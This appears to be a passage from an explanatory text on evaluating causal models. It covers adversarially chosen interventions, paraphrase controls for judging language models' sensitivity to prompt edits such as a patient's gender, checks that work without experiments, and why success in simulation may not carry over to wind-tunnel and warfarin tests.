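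For the Gaussian pair, the two models predict means of 0.8a and 0 for Y when an intervention sets X to a, so a larger a separates the predictions more. If the intervention carries a penalty of λa², the separation minus the penalty is greatest at a = 0.8/(2λ), or at the largest permitted value if that is smaller.

Eslami tested the method on a chain of four variables with unknown arrow directions, which allows eight causal models. Choosing interventions by disagreement identified the right model after 1.5 experiments on average, while choosing them at random took 2.24. The simulation had no noise, and ordinary observational data could already have ruled out some of the eight models, so the advantage could be quite different in a real application.

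Adversarial tests have several weaknesses:

- The worst of many noisy errors looks bad even for a perfect model. With 100 interventions and 25 patients for each, the largest error in an estimated recovery rate would typically exceed 0.25. Repeating the worst intervention with new patients shows whether the error is real.
- An extreme intervention may reveal only that the model extrapolates badly, and not that it has the wrong causal structure. Eslami suggests limiting the choice to feasible interventions with adequate overlap.
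- Repeatedly choosing tests to expose a model, and then correcting it, can lead to overfitting to those tests. A final set of interventions should play no part in this process.
- If all the candidate models share a mistake, they will agree on the wrong answer and the method will not look there.

A model that passes the test has matched the real system only on interventions the adversary could choose, and only in ways the metric can measure.

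### Controls for edited prompts

With a language model, the equivalent of swapping the intervention is editing the prompt. We might change "a patient who took the drug" to "a patient whom we assign to the drug" and see whether the predicted recovery rate moves from 0.45 towards 0.65. But language models also respond to changes in wording that do not affect the meaning.

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows that counting how often a model's answers change when a patient's gender is changed can give a misleading measure of its sensitivity to gender. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, changed its answer 14.9% of the time when the patient's gender was changed in 919 medical exam questions. It changed 14.1% of its answers when a sentence was paraphrased with no change in meaning, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant.

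They recommend comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text, because paraphrasing more of the text changed more answers. On one question about medical care, paraphrasing 5% of the text changed 6% of answers, while paraphrasing 60% changed 14%.

Yang and colleagues then repeated an earlier study of how edits to patient descriptions affect medical advice. Only five of their 120 tests on two Llama 3.1 models showed an effect significantly larger than a paraphrase's. All five tested expressive language, such as exclamations, on the smaller model. Asking the same question several times to measure random variation between answers was not an adequate control. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 had effects larger than this variation, but 12 of those effects were no larger than a paraphrase's.

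A test also needs controls that show it can tell real effects from spurious ones. In one study, the positive control was to change the patient's gender and ask whether the patient was male, which changed 87% of the smaller model's answers. The negative control was to raise the patient's age by one year and ask the same question. Four of five measures found no significant effect, and the fifth was borderline.

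Counting changed answers can miss small effects. When Yang and colleagues changed the gender in short biographies, Qwen3-32B's answers about the person's profession changed only 0.7 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase. But changing a biography from male to female consistently raised the model's probability of "nurse" relative to "professor". Some commercial models do not provide these probabilities, which limits the use of tests that compare them.

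A null result can occur even when the edit affects the model's answers, because paraphrases sometimes change the meaning slightly, which makes them a stricter comparison than intended, and because several of the datasets were small. On a causal question, a significant difference shows that the model distinguishes observing from setting, but the new answer may still be wrong.

### Testing without interventional data

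Without experiments, we can check a model's answers against what we already know. An intervention can't change anything that happened before it, so any answer that predicts such a change is wrong. The conditional answer fails this test because it changes the patients' severity, which was determined before the intervention. The density-ratio weights that ignored severity also fail, because 90% of patients in the reweighted data are severely ill.

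This test needs only ordinary records and the order of events, so any developer can run it. But a model that gives the insensitive answer passes, and so does one that adjusts for severity but not for another confounder.

Bounds provide another check, because a prediction outside them must be wrong. In the hospital example, however, the correct, conditional and insensitive answers all lie inside the bounds calculated earlier.

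A third option is to train several models with different causal assumptions and compare their predictions. If the models fit the records equally well but predict different results for an intervention, the prediction depends on the assumptions. Matching predictions are weaker evidence, because the models may share a false assumption.

None of these checks can confirm a causal effect, and even a small randomised experiment adds a kind of evidence that they cannot provide. Ding and colleagues tested this with simulated dominoes by giving a method the same number of extra records from either interventions or ordinary observation. The method recovered the whole causal graph with the extra interventional records, but could not determine the directions of six arrows with the observational ones.

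### Why success in simulation may not transfer

Simulators make most of these tests easy because they can provide the correct answer to any interventional query. *CausalProfiler* (Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that randomly generates causal systems, data and questions under assumptions the user states. It can include questions that cannot be answered from the data, so researchers can test how methods behave when their assumptions fail.

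But a good score applies to the simulated systems, and even changing the simulator can remove the advantage of interventional training. *DoTime*'s interventional and observational networks both got the direction right only about half the time on two sets of simulated systems unlike their training data, one with changing rules and the other with continuous time.

Tests on real systems gave mixed results. In a small wind tunnel, the network, which had trained only on simulations, had to predict a fan's speed after a sudden change in its setting. Its error was 48% lower than that of a baseline that repeated the last reading before the change. But it predicted almost the same average speed every time, about 1,530, while the true average varied around 1,728 with a typical deviation of 63. Someone who had run the experiment before could have predicted 1,728 every time and been much closer, so the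 average-intervention baseline would have beaten the network on this measure.

In another test, the network predicted the concentration of warfarin, a blood thinner, in patients' blood. In four of five training runs, its predictions had a correlation of 0.72 to 0.89 with the measurements. In the fifth, the correlation was about −0.87. The average error was only 0.5% lower than that of repeating the last value, so most of the runs would have looked successful if judged by correlation alone but useless if judged by error. With only one run, the correlation could have had the opposite sign.
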